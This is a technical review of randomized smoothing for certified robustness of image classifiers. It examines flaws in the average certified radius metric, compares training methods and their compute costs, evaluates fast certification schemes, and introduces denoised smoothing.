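One survey covered 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods, published at four major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Nine of the papers reported the average certified radius (ACR). Ten of the 13 claimed to beat all earlier methods, and seven of those ten based the claim on the ACR alone, because their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

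### How a one-class classifier can score well

Suppose a classifier returns "cat" for every input. On pictures of cats, every noisy copy gets the right answer, so CERTIFY returns the largest radius that the certification budget allows. If cats make up a share s of the test images, then

ACR = s · σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

where n is the budget and α the permitted risk of error. The ACR grows without limit as n increases, although the classifier is wrong about everything except cats. Sun and colleagues proved this for any number of classes K, since the most common class always has a share of at least 1/K.

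However, ACR grows very slowly with the number of noisy copies. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the test set, so with the standard 100,000 copies per image, a classifier that always predicts the same class has an ACR of only 0.38 at σ = 1. It would need about 150 million copies per image to match the 0.534 that Gaussian training reached in Sun and colleagues' comparison. With ten or more classes, the theorem shows a flaw in the definition of ACR but hardly a practical way to inflate it.

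The flaw matters more with two classes. Sun and colleagues compared two classifiers on a balanced two-class dataset, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always returns the same class. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its smoothed version classifies all images correctly.

| Noisy copies | One class: lower bound on p_A | One class: ACR | 90% right: lower bound on p_A | 90% right: ACR |
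|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.565 | 0.71 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.750 | 0.78 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.913 | 0.82 | 0.909 |

The one-class classifier scores higher than the other with 50 copies, lower with 100, and higher again with 200 or more. More copies tighten the lower bound for both classifiers. The one-class classifier's score has no upper limit, but the other's can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With the standard number of copies, the one-class classifier would score about 1.91 and the other about 1.26.

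The leads in the table are small, and the example was built to produce them, but it still shows that a comparison made with one budget may not hold for another. The result at large budgets is more troubling, because a classifier that is wrong on half the images has a much higher ACR than one that is right on all of them.

### Where the extra radius comes from

Sun and colleagues call an image easy if p_A, the probability of the correct class, is above one half, and hard otherwise. The radius rises so steeply near p_A = 1 that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to an image's radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Hard images have a radius of zero, and a small increase that leaves p_A below one half doesn't change that.

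None of the training methods uses the ACR as its loss, so the metric's bias toward easy images need not carry over to the trained networks. To check, Sun and colleagues plotted the distribution of p_A over the CIFAR-10 test images. At every noise level, networks trained with the specialised methods had more images with p_A near 0 and more with p_A near 1 than networks trained with Gaussian noise alone.

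The table shows this for σ = 0.5, using their certified accuracies. An image certified at radius 1.0 has a p_A of at least about 0.977. The last column gives the ratio of average gradient lengths on easy and hard images, which measures their relative influence on training.

| Training | p_A below 0.5 (% of images) | 0.5 to 0.977 | Above 0.977 | Gradient length, easy ÷ hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
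| Gaussian, four copies | 31.3 | 45.0 | 23.7 | 0.45 |
| SmoothAdv | 34.7 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 1.00 |
| Consistency | 35.9 | 28.2 | 35.9 | 0.78 |
| SmoothMix | 39.4 | 23.0 | 37.6 | 0.99 |
| CAT-RS | 37.7 | 23.8 | 38.5 | 4.28 |

The middle group shrinks by up to half. Most of the difference goes to the top group, but the bottom group also grows, so more images end up without a correct majority. These are shares of the test set, so we can't tell from them which images got worse.

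The gradients support the same conclusion less firmly. CAT-RS reverses the imbalance of Gaussian training, with an average gradient length of 30.45 on easy images and 7.12 on hard ones. This is partly by design, since CAT-RS drops the largest losses of hard images and adds a worst-case loss for easy ones. But the ratio of easy to hard gradient lengths doesn't predict how many images a method loses. SmoothMix has a ratio of about 1 but more hard images than CAT-RS. Consistency regularization has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR.

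Sun and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, but their figures include one exception. At σ = 1, CAT-RS matched Gaussian training's clean accuracy of 43.6% and certified more images at every other radius listed. A test on 500 images could miss a small loss, but specialised training evidently does not always cause large losses on hard images.

### Raising the ACR on purpose

If the ACR mainly measures performance on easy images, a training method designed to neglect the hard ones should score well. Sun and colleagues built one by making three changes to Gaussian training, described below for CIFAR-10.

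1. Train normally, with four noisy copies per image, for the first 60 or 70 of 150 epochs.
2. Estimate p_A for every training image from 100 noisy copies. Discard images below 0.5 at σ = 0.25, or below 0.4 at higher noise. This leaves 91% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1. The number of training steps stays the same, so the remaining images come up more often.
3. Every ten epochs, compute a rough certified radius for each remaining image from 16 noisy copies, and show images with larger radii more often. An image that is right on all 16 copies comes up about 1.6 times as often as one with a small radius.
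4. Replace easy noise with harder noise. If the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, move the noise in the direction that increases the loss, then rescale it to its original length. Repeat until the network makes a mistake or the limit of three to six steps is reached.

The density of Gaussian noise depends only on its length, so the altered noise in step 4 has the same density as the original. CAT-RS also perturbs the noise, but only within a fixed distance of the original sample. Sun and colleagues fix only the length, so their search can move farther from the original sample. The search leaves noise that already causes a mistake unchanged, so it adds nothing for hard images.

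The new method had an ACR of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. CAT-RS, the best earlier method in the comparison, had 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815. Only the lead at σ = 1 is clear, because over three training runs the new method averaged 0.561 at σ = 0.25, slightly below CAT-RS, and 0.759 at σ = 0.5, just above it.

On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues left out the reweighting in step 3 to save time. Their version achieved most of the best earlier method's gain in ACR over Gaussian training. At σ = 0.25, Gaussian training had an ACR of 0.476, SmoothAdv 0.532 and the new method 0.529, so the new method achieved 0.053 of the 0.056 gain, or 94.6%. The shares were 96.5% at σ = 0.5 and 85.2% at σ = 1.

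Neglecting hard images is therefore enough to reproduce most of the progress in ACR, but this does not show that the earlier methods improved it in the same way. Sun and colleagues also tested each change separately, and the results at σ = 0.25 suggest a more complicated explanation. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Change to Gaussian training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
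| None | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0.486 |
| Discard hard images | 81.2 | 69.3 | 53.7 | 36.8 | 0.515 |
| Reweight images | 81.3 | 69.4 | 53.3 | 36.3 | 0.512 |
| Adversarial noise | 76.7 | 66.7 | 55.6 | 44.3 | 0.537 |
| All three | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 0.564 |

Discarding hard training images and reweighting each barely lowered clean accuracy and improved certified accuracy at every nonzero radius. The loss of clean accuracy came from the adversarial noise, the only change that neither removes images nor reduces their weight. At σ = 0.5, discarding a fifth of the training set lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points, but at σ = 1, discarding 42% lowered it from 51.5% to 46.8%.

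One likely reason is that the network could not have learned to classify many of the discarded images. If it still misclassifies most noisy copies of an image after 60 epochs, it may never recognise that image at that noise level, and further training on it would do little to help the network classify new images.

### All methods in one comparison

Published results are hard to compare because the baselines and test sets differ. Sun and colleagues tested all the main methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set with the standard budget, using released networks where they existed and retraining the others. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. "Modified Gaussian" is Sun and colleagues' own method.

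| σ | Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.486 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 40.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.529 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.544 |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.547 |
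| 0.25 | SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| 0.25 | Modified Gaussian | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | MACER | 64.7 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 19.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.680 |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.684 |
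| 0.5 | Consistency | 64.1 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 42.9 | 35.9 | 22.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.716 |
| 0.5 | SmoothMix | 60.6 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.738 |
| 0.5 | CAT-RS | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.757 |
| 0.5 | Modified Gaussian | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.760 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 0.534 |
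| 1.0 | MACER | 39.5 | 36.9 | 34.6 | 31.7 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.8 | 0.760 |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 43.7 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 30.5 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 13.4 | 0.790 |
| 1.0 | Consistency | 45.7 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 11.6 | 0.757 |
| 1.0 | SmoothMix | 42.4 | 39.4 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 30.0 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 0.788 |
| 1.0 | CAT-RS | 43.2 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 14.2 | 0.815 |
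| 1.0 | Modified Gaussian | 42.0 | 39.4 | 36.5 | 33.9 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 20.6 | 16.1 | 0.844 |

Gaussian training has the best clean accuracy at every noise level and the lowest certified accuracy from radius 0.75 upwards. Between radius 0 and 0.75, the ranking depends on σ. At radius 0.5, Gaussian training is behind every other method when σ = 0.25 but still ahead of MACER when σ = 1.

The loss at small radii barely lowers the ACR. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS correctly classifies 640 fewer of the 10,000 test images than Gaussian training. The ACR is the area under the certified accuracy curve, and this loss lowers it by about 0.009, while the gain at larger radii raises it by about 0.20.

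Gaussian training does better here than in older comparisons. Its ACR at σ = 0.25 is 0.486, compared with the 0.416 that Zhai and colleagues reported in the 2020 MACER paper. Zhai and colleagues tested 500 images and trained on one noisy copy per image at a time, whereas Sun and colleagues trained on four. Jeong and colleagues measured 0.424 for a one-copy network on the full test set, so the choice of test images explains little of the difference. Most of it probably comes from the extra copies, which the specialised methods already used.

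The stronger baseline reduces those methods' apparent gains, but much less at high noise levels. Going from one copy to four closes about 45% of the ACR gap between Gaussian training and CAT-RS at σ = 0.25, 16% at σ = 0.5 and 8% at σ = 1.

SmoothAdv has a higher ACR than MACER at all three noise levels. This reverses the 2020 result but agrees with the retest in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. The scores are close at σ = 0.5, with 0.684 for SmoothAdv and 0.680 for MACER. Jeong and colleagues reported the same figure for SmoothAdv but 0.691 for MACER, which put MACER ahead. The retest used a SmoothAdv network with more aggressive settings, so which method scores higher at this noise level depends on the networks compared.

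### Measuring progress without the ACR

Sun and colleagues write that the field has made progress with the specialised methods, because certified accuracy at large radii rose. For comparisons with a fixed budget and risk of error, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. This corresponds to choosing a radius first and then looking for the network that certifies the most images at that radius.

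Applied to their own table, without the modified Gaussian method, this measure gives the following results.

| Radius | Gaussian (%) | Best specialised method (%) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3 | 78.7 | MACER |
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 68.3 | MACER |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 58.8 | CAT-RS |
| 0.75 | 34.0 | 48.2 | CAT-RS |
| 1.0 | 23.8 | 38.5 | CAT-RS |
| 1.5 | 13.1 | 27.1 | CAT-RS |
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 19.3 | CAT-RS |
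| 2.5 | 2.3 | 14.2 | CAT-RS |

Specialised training certifies more images than Gaussian training at every radius in the table except 0. CAT-RS, which also has the highest ACR of these methods, certifies the most from 0.5 upwards. The heavy losses at σ = 1 disappear because anyone interested in small radii would choose a lower noise level. But that choice requires knowing how large the attacks will be, and any single network still trades off accuracy at small radii against accuracy at large ones.

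A classifier that always predicts the majority class is correct on every example of that class, so its certified accuracy equals the class's share of the data. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* gives the opposite as one reason for using certified accuracy, claiming that such a classifier cannot score well. Even on balanced CIFAR-10, a one-class classifier would certify 10% of the images at every radius up to 3.8 at σ = 1, which is more than Gaussian training certifies at radius 2.0. Certified accuracy at a large radius therefore needs to be read together with clean accuracy.

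When the budget varies, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, measured with a large number of copies such as 100,000. Anyone can then work out the certified accuracy for a smaller budget without running the network again:

1. Suppose the noise level is 1 and a device can afford only 100 copies per image, with a 1% risk of error. The desired radius is 0.5.
2. The lower bound on p_A must be at least Φ(0.5), or 0.69. To get such a bound from 100 copies, an image needs a true p_A of about 0.81.
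3. For the modified Gaussian network, 31.6% of the test images have a p_A of at least 0.81, so this is its expected certified accuracy. With the standard budget it is 36.5%.

Certified accuracy at radius r is roughly the share of images with p_A above Φ(r/σ), so the conversion also works in reverse, turning existing results into distributions of p_A. For a single noise level, the distribution contains the same information as the usual curve and makes it easy to change the budget.

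Sun and colleagues count one network as better than another only if it has more images above every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1. CAT-RS meets this standard against SmoothMix at σ = 0.5 and 1, but no method meets it against Gaussian training on CIFAR-10, because Gaussian training always has the best clean accuracy. Small random differences can decide the outcome. At σ = 0.25, the modified Gaussian network beats CAT-RS throughout, but the average of three such networks is slightly below CAT-RS at radius 0.75 (48.15% against 48.2%).

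### Whether hard images should count equally

Metrics can't determine how much accuracy on hard images is worth giving up. Jeong and colleagues deliberately gave some up in CAT-RS. They argue that making a network more robust on one input can lower its accuracy on others, so training should require less robustness on inputs where the network has low confidence.

Sun and colleagues reply with the example of face recognition, where a system could have a high ACR and never learn to recognize some difficult faces. Averages over a test set would hide this, as would certified accuracy at any single radius. The concern is more serious because smoothing already makes accuracy uneven across classes. The same tradeoff might be acceptable for a filter that needs strong guarantees only on clear cases and can pass the rest to a person, provided it abstains on hard images instead of misclassifying them.

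*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still treats the ACR as an important quantity alongside certified accuracy. It also derives how much certified accuracy falls on average when the budget is smaller, which addresses one of Sun and colleagues' objections. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and practical security, finds more broadly that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

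In their later work on noise levels that vary by input, Sun and colleagues compared methods radius by radius in their main results. One version of their system chooses between two classifiers for each image, one specialised for σ = 0.25 and the other for σ = 1. For σ = 1 they used the modified Gaussian network, which they had trained to maximise the ACR, because it performs very well at large radii. Its weakness on hard images matters less there, since the system can send those images to the σ = 0.25 classifier.

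## What training and certification cost

Some of the specialised training methods take more than 50 times as long as Gaussian training. Certification time does not depend on the training method, because CERTIFY runs every network on the same number of noisy copies of each input. Certifying a full test set can take longer than training the network.

### Counting passes through the network

Most training time is spent running the network on noisy images and computing gradients. Call one forward run plus one gradient calculation a pass. Gaussian training needs one pass per image in each epoch. MACER uses k noisy copies of each image, so it needs k passes. SmoothAdv uses m noisy copies and T attack steps, so it needs about m(T + 1) passes.

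Zhai and colleagues timed the three methods at σ = 0.25 on the same machine, with one P100 graphics processor (GPU) for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | Passes per image | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 1 | 31.4 | 150 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 16 | 504.0 | 440 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 88 | 1,990.1 | 150 | 82.9 |
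| ImageNet | Gaussian | 1 | 2,154.5 | 90 | 53.9 |
| ImageNet | MACER | 2 | 3,537.1 | 120 | 117.9 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 3 | 7,723.8 | 90 | 193.1 |

On CIFAR-10, an epoch of MACER took almost exactly 16 times as long as one of Gaussian training. SmoothAdv took 63 times as long, less than the 88 expected from counting passes, probably because an attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the network's weights. If skipping the weight gradient saves a third of each attack pass, the count becomes 8 × (10 × ⅔ + 1), or about 61.

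The count is less accurate on ImageNet, where MACER took 1.6 times as long as Gaussian training and SmoothAdv took 3.6 times as long. Loading the images takes the same time for every method, which may explain why MACER's figure is low, but it doesn't explain why SmoothAdv's is high.

### Epochs and total hours

On CIFAR-10, an epoch of MACER takes a quarter as long as an epoch of SmoothAdv, but the whole training run is only 26% shorter because Zhai and colleagues trained MACER for 440 epochs and SmoothAdv for 150. On ImageNet, where they trained MACER for 120 epochs and SmoothAdv for 90, MACER takes 54% less time per epoch and 39% less overall.

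Training MACER on CIFAR-10 for only 150 epochs took 21 hours. At σ = 0.25, the shorter run lowered the average certified radius (ACR) from 0.556 to 0.531, slightly below SmoothAdv's 0.538. Clean accuracy fell from 81% to 76%, while certified accuracy at radius 0.75 fell by only one point, to 42%. At σ = 0.5, the shorter run had an ACR of 0.712, compared with 0.709 for SmoothAdv, but it certified fewer images at radius 1.5 (21% compared with 29%).

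Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that MACER matches SmoothAdv in a quarter of the time is reasonable at σ = 0.25 but not at σ = 0.5. They list 82.9 hours for SmoothAdv at both noise levels, although the SmoothAdv network at σ = 0.5 used two noisy copies per image instead of eight. Based on the number of passes, training that network should have taken about 21 hours, the same as the short MACER run and a third as long as the full one.

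SmoothAdv can use less compute at σ = 0.25 too. In Salman and colleagues' results, a network trained with four noisy copies and two attack steps came within three percentage points of the 88-pass network at every radius. Training it takes 12 passes per image, fewer than MACER's 16. Consistency regularization takes two, and in Sun and colleagues' comparison it had a higher ACR than SmoothAdv or MACER at σ = 0.25 and 0.5.

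### A second set of measurements

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, found that training a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 took 46 times as long with SmoothAdv as with standard training, 21 times as long with MACER and 5 times as long with SmoothMix. SmoothAdv took 63 times as long as Gaussian training, and MACER 47 times as long, based on Zhai and colleagues' total hours.

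Part of the difference probably comes from the length of the baseline run. These factors compare whole training runs, so a longer baseline lowers the factor for every other method. Zhai and colleagues ran Gaussian training for 150 epochs, while Vaishnavi and colleagues ran it for 200. If Vaishnavi and colleagues also ran standard training for 200 epochs, adjusting Zhai and colleagues' baseline to that length would lower their factor for SmoothAdv from 63 to 47, close to the 46 that Vaishnavi and colleagues measured.

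For MACER, the adjustment gives 35, still well above 21. With the same published settings, SmoothAdv took 1.3 times as long as MACER in the first set of measurements and 2.2 times as long in the second. The baseline cannot affect this ratio, so the rest of the difference must come from the hardware or software.

With two noisy copies and four attack steps, SmoothMix needs about 12 passes per image, but in Vaishnavi and colleagues' tests an epoch took only 5.3 times as long as with Gaussian training. They used batches of 256 images for SmoothMix and 128 for Gaussian training. Small batches of small images can leave a GPU partly idle, which would make Gaussian training slower per image.

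### Learning from a robust teacher

Anyone who switches to a new network architecture has to pay for robust training again. Vaishnavi and colleagues proposed certified robustness transfer (CRT) to avoid this. It trains a new network, the student, to imitate a robust network that already exists, the teacher:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to each image in a batch, one noisy copy per image.
2. Run the teacher and the student on the same noisy copies.
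3. Update the student's weights to reduce the Euclidean distance between its softmax probabilities and the teacher's.

CRT's loss does not use the ground-truth labels, and the teacher runs only a forward pass. On the three architectures tested, CRT training took 5% to 13% longer than Gaussian training.

A student that matched the teacher on every noisy copy would get the same votes and the same certified radii. If the match is imperfect, the student's average probability for the correct class is at least the teacher's minus the average difference between them. For example, if the teacher averages 0.95 and the average difference is 0.02, the student averages at least 0.93. Vaishnavi and colleagues justify their method with a much weaker bound, which guarantees only that the probability is at least zero even when the two networks agree perfectly.

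The next table compares CRT with direct SmoothMix training of the same architectures on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. The teacher, a 110-layer residual network also trained with SmoothMix, had an ACR of 0.550.

| Architecture | ACR, SmoothMix | ACR, CRT | Hours, SmoothMix | Hours, CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt29 | 0.516 | 0.558 | 45.2 | 4.8 |
| DLA | 0.551 | 0.554 | 35.6 | 3.5 |
| RegNetX | 0.538 | 0.564 | 15.4 | 3.4 |

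CRT was about eight times as fast as direct training on average, and all three students had a slightly higher ACR than their teacher. They also had a higher ACR than directly trained networks, partly because CRT used a different training schedule. When Vaishnavi and colleagues used CRT's schedule for direct training with SmoothMix, the three networks' ACRs rose to 0.528, 0.559 and 0.547, so DLA did slightly better with direct training than with CRT.

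The eightfold speed-up excludes the 19 hours spent training the teacher. With those hours included, training the three students took 30.7 hours instead of 96.2, about a third of the time. The teacher's share of the total training time shrinks with each new student, and students can also serve as teachers. In a chain of three networks, each trained on the previous one's outputs, the ACRs were 0.558, 0.570 and 0.559.

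If no teacher exists, a smaller network can be trained as one. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a 20-layer network with SmoothMix and used it to teach a 110-layer one. This took 10 hours in total, compared with 19 for training the larger network directly, and gave an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.540 instead of 0.550.

This shortcut worked much less well on ImageNet, where it used an 18-layer network to train a 50-layer one. The table gives the ACR at σ = 0.5.

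| Training method | ResNet-18 teacher | ResNet-50 student | ResNet-50 trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| SmoothMix | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 |
| MACER | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.653 |

The students only matched their teachers, so their ACR was 12% to 17% lower than with direct training. Here CRT lost most of the improvement that people usually want from a larger network. Vaishnavi and colleagues describe CRT as effective on ImageNet because the students are comparable to their teachers.

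The directly trained MACER network also scores far below the 0.831 that Zhai and colleagues reported at this noise level, as did the network in Liu and colleagues' rerun. MACER saves time on ImageNet, but it may not reach its published accuracy there.

### The cost of certifying an image

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on one GPU to certify a CIFAR-10 image using 100,000 noisy copies, and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying the CIFAR-10 test set takes 42 hours. That is about 30 times as long as Gaussian training took in Zhai and colleagues' measurements, although they used a different GPU. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE*. This helps explain why most ImageNet results come from only 500 images.

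Certification is still slow on newer hardware. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that certification on an A100 GPU took 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and, with a vision transformer, 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, it took over 11 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, even with a compact network. Running a diffusion model on each noisy copy would add to these times.

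Many images need far fewer than 100,000 noisy copies. To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5, the lower bound on p_A must be at least 0.841. With a failure probability of 0.1%, 40 copies are enough if the classifier gives them all the same label, and roughly 400 are enough if it gives 90% of them the same label. Robust training makes near-unanimous votes more common, so it can reduce the number of copies needed to certify a fixed radius.

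Voracek's 2024 method takes advantage of this by stopping the sampling early. The usual confidence interval assumes a fixed number of copies, so he uses confidence sequences, which remain valid whenever the sampling stops, and the standard guarantee still applies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that his method took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 24.9 per ImageNet image in its comparison. Certified accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary sampling's at every radius.

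### RRISE: predicting the vote

RRISE replaces sampling with a second network, the surrogate, which looks at the clean image once and predicts how the noisy copies would vote.

1. Run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record each class's share of the votes.
2. Start the surrogate as a copy of the base classifier and retrain its last layer to predict these vote shares from the clean image.
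3. Take a set of calibration images that the surrogate has not seen. For each one, subtract a sampled lower bound on the predicted class's vote share from the surrogate's prediction.
4. Choose an offset δ that is at least as large as most of these differences. With a permitted failure rate of 25%, it covers about three quarters of them.
5. For a new image with a predicted top-class probability q, return the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

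For example, with q = 0.95, δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.37 instead of 0.41.

RRISE's first step takes 500 million forward runs on CIFAR-10, but certifying each image afterward takes one run instead of 10,000. RRISE therefore uses fewer runs overall only after certifying about 50,000 images on CIFAR-10 or 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Adaptive methods need only 2,400 to 2,800 runs per CIFAR-10 image, so RRISE must certify about 180,000 to 210,000 images before it uses fewer runs than they do.

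RRISE's guarantee is weaker than CERTIFY's. CERTIFY's failure probability of 0.1% applies to each image separately, whereas RRISE's failure rate is an average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration images. The main experiments allow the surrogate to overestimate p_A on up to 25% of such images.

A lower failure rate requires a larger offset δ, which soon makes the largest certifiable radius small. The surrogate's probability cannot exceed 1, so the radius can be at most σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ). The table applies this limit to the offsets that *RRISE* reports.

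| Permitted failure rate | δ, CIFAR-10 | Largest radius (σ = 0.25) | δ, CIFAR-100 | Largest radius (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.57 | none |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.76 | none |

CIFAR-100 is a 100-class version of CIFAR-10. No image in CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet can get a certificate even at a failure rate of 1%, which is ten times CERTIFY's.

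This also casts doubt on the main result, that certified accuracy at radius 0 stays within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling result on all four datasets. The reported CIFAR-100 figure is 33.91% at every failure rate, including those at which no certificate is possible. It therefore appears to measure how often the surrogate predicts the correct class, whether or not it can certify the image.

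If the surrogate also supplies the prediction, that prediction is not certified, because the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. The surrogate is an ordinary network, so an attacker may change its answer with a perturbation much shorter than the certified radius. Calibration does not prevent this, because attacked images do not come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Protection against attacks still requires a prediction from the smoothed classifier, which means classifying some noisy copies of the image.

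### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing: approximating the vote

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing needs neither a surrogate nor training on noise. It estimates the effect of the noise from the network's behaviour at the clean image:

1. Run the network once to get its features φ(x), the numbers that enter the last layer. Also compute J, the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each colour value.
2. Assume that the features change linearly under noise, so that φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε. The network's raw scores then approximately follow a Gaussian distribution. Its spread also includes an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
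3. Replace this Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The formula for this conversion is called the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability. Compute a lower bound from this count and use it in the usual radius formula.

Each sample is a short list of numbers, one per class, and doesn't require running the network. The method took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, about 14 times faster than ordinary sampling on the same hardware, and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, about 11 times faster. On a Raspberry Pi, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds, a 494-fold speed-up.

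*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calls its guarantee formal, but the lower bound accounts only for the random error in step 4, not for errors in the two approximations before it. The paper proves that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution it replaces when the scores vary little, but the radius includes no correction for the difference. The linear approximation is meant for small perturbations, but at σ = 0.5, noisy CIFAR-10 images are about 28 from the originals in ℓ2 distance.

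The paper's own results show that the approximation fails. For the clean-trained CIFAR-10 network, ordinary sampling gave a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0 and zero at radius 1.0, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported 85.4% and 75.2%. With 100,000 noisy copies, sampling measures the vote almost exactly, so it misses a correct majority only when that majority is extremely narrow. On roughly three quarters of the test images, the new method therefore reports a certificate for a class that does not win the real vote. On ImageNet, the figures at radius 0 were 0.4% with sampling and 67.0% with the approximation. The approximation's radii are estimates from a simplified model of the network, and the smoothing theorem does not guarantee them.

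## Denoising the input before a pretrained classifier

The training methods described so far all teach a network to recognise noisy images. The alternative is to keep a classifier trained on clean images, which fails on noisy ones, and put a second network in front of it to remove the noise. This makes large pretrained models usable for smoothing. On ImageNet, such a combination certifies far more images at small radii than SmoothAdv or MACER. At large radii, it needs some training on denoised images to certify more than they do.

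### Why the certificate still holds

Denoised smoothing treats the two networks together as the base classifier. With D for the denoiser and f for the pretrained classifier, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(D(x + ε)) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The smoothing theorem applies to f(D(·)) because it holds for any function that assigns a class to every input. CERTIFY counts the predictions of f(D(·)) under noise, so a poor denoiser lowers p_A and shrinks the radius but cannot make the certificate wrong. The guarantee covers only the smoothed version of f(D(·)) and does not make f more robust.

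The system must add noise before it denoises the image. If it denoised first, the certificate would cover changes to the denoised image, and an attacker might find a tiny change to the original that the denoiser turns into a large one. Salman and colleagues list several earlier defences that tried to clean attacked images without a certificate and were later broken by stronger attacks. Their denoiser has an easier task because it only has to remove Gaussian noise of a known strength.

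### Denoised smoothing and its limits

Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers with two losses. One is the squared difference between the denoised image and the original. The other, the stability loss, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised image and the label it gives the clean image. This second loss trains the denoiser to preserve the features the classifier uses. The resulting images had strange artefacts but led to higher certified accuracy.

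The stability loss needs gradients through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. Users who can only query their classifier have to train the denoiser on other networks and hope it transfers to theirs. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for both cases.

| Dataset | Base classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian training, no denoiser | 59 | 45 | 21 | 13 |
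| CIFAR-10 | Denoiser, full access to classifier | 56 | 41 | 19 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoiser, queries only | 45 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian training, no denoiser | 62 | 52 | 39 | 29 |
| ImageNet | Denoiser, full access to classifier | 50 | 33 | 14 | 6 |
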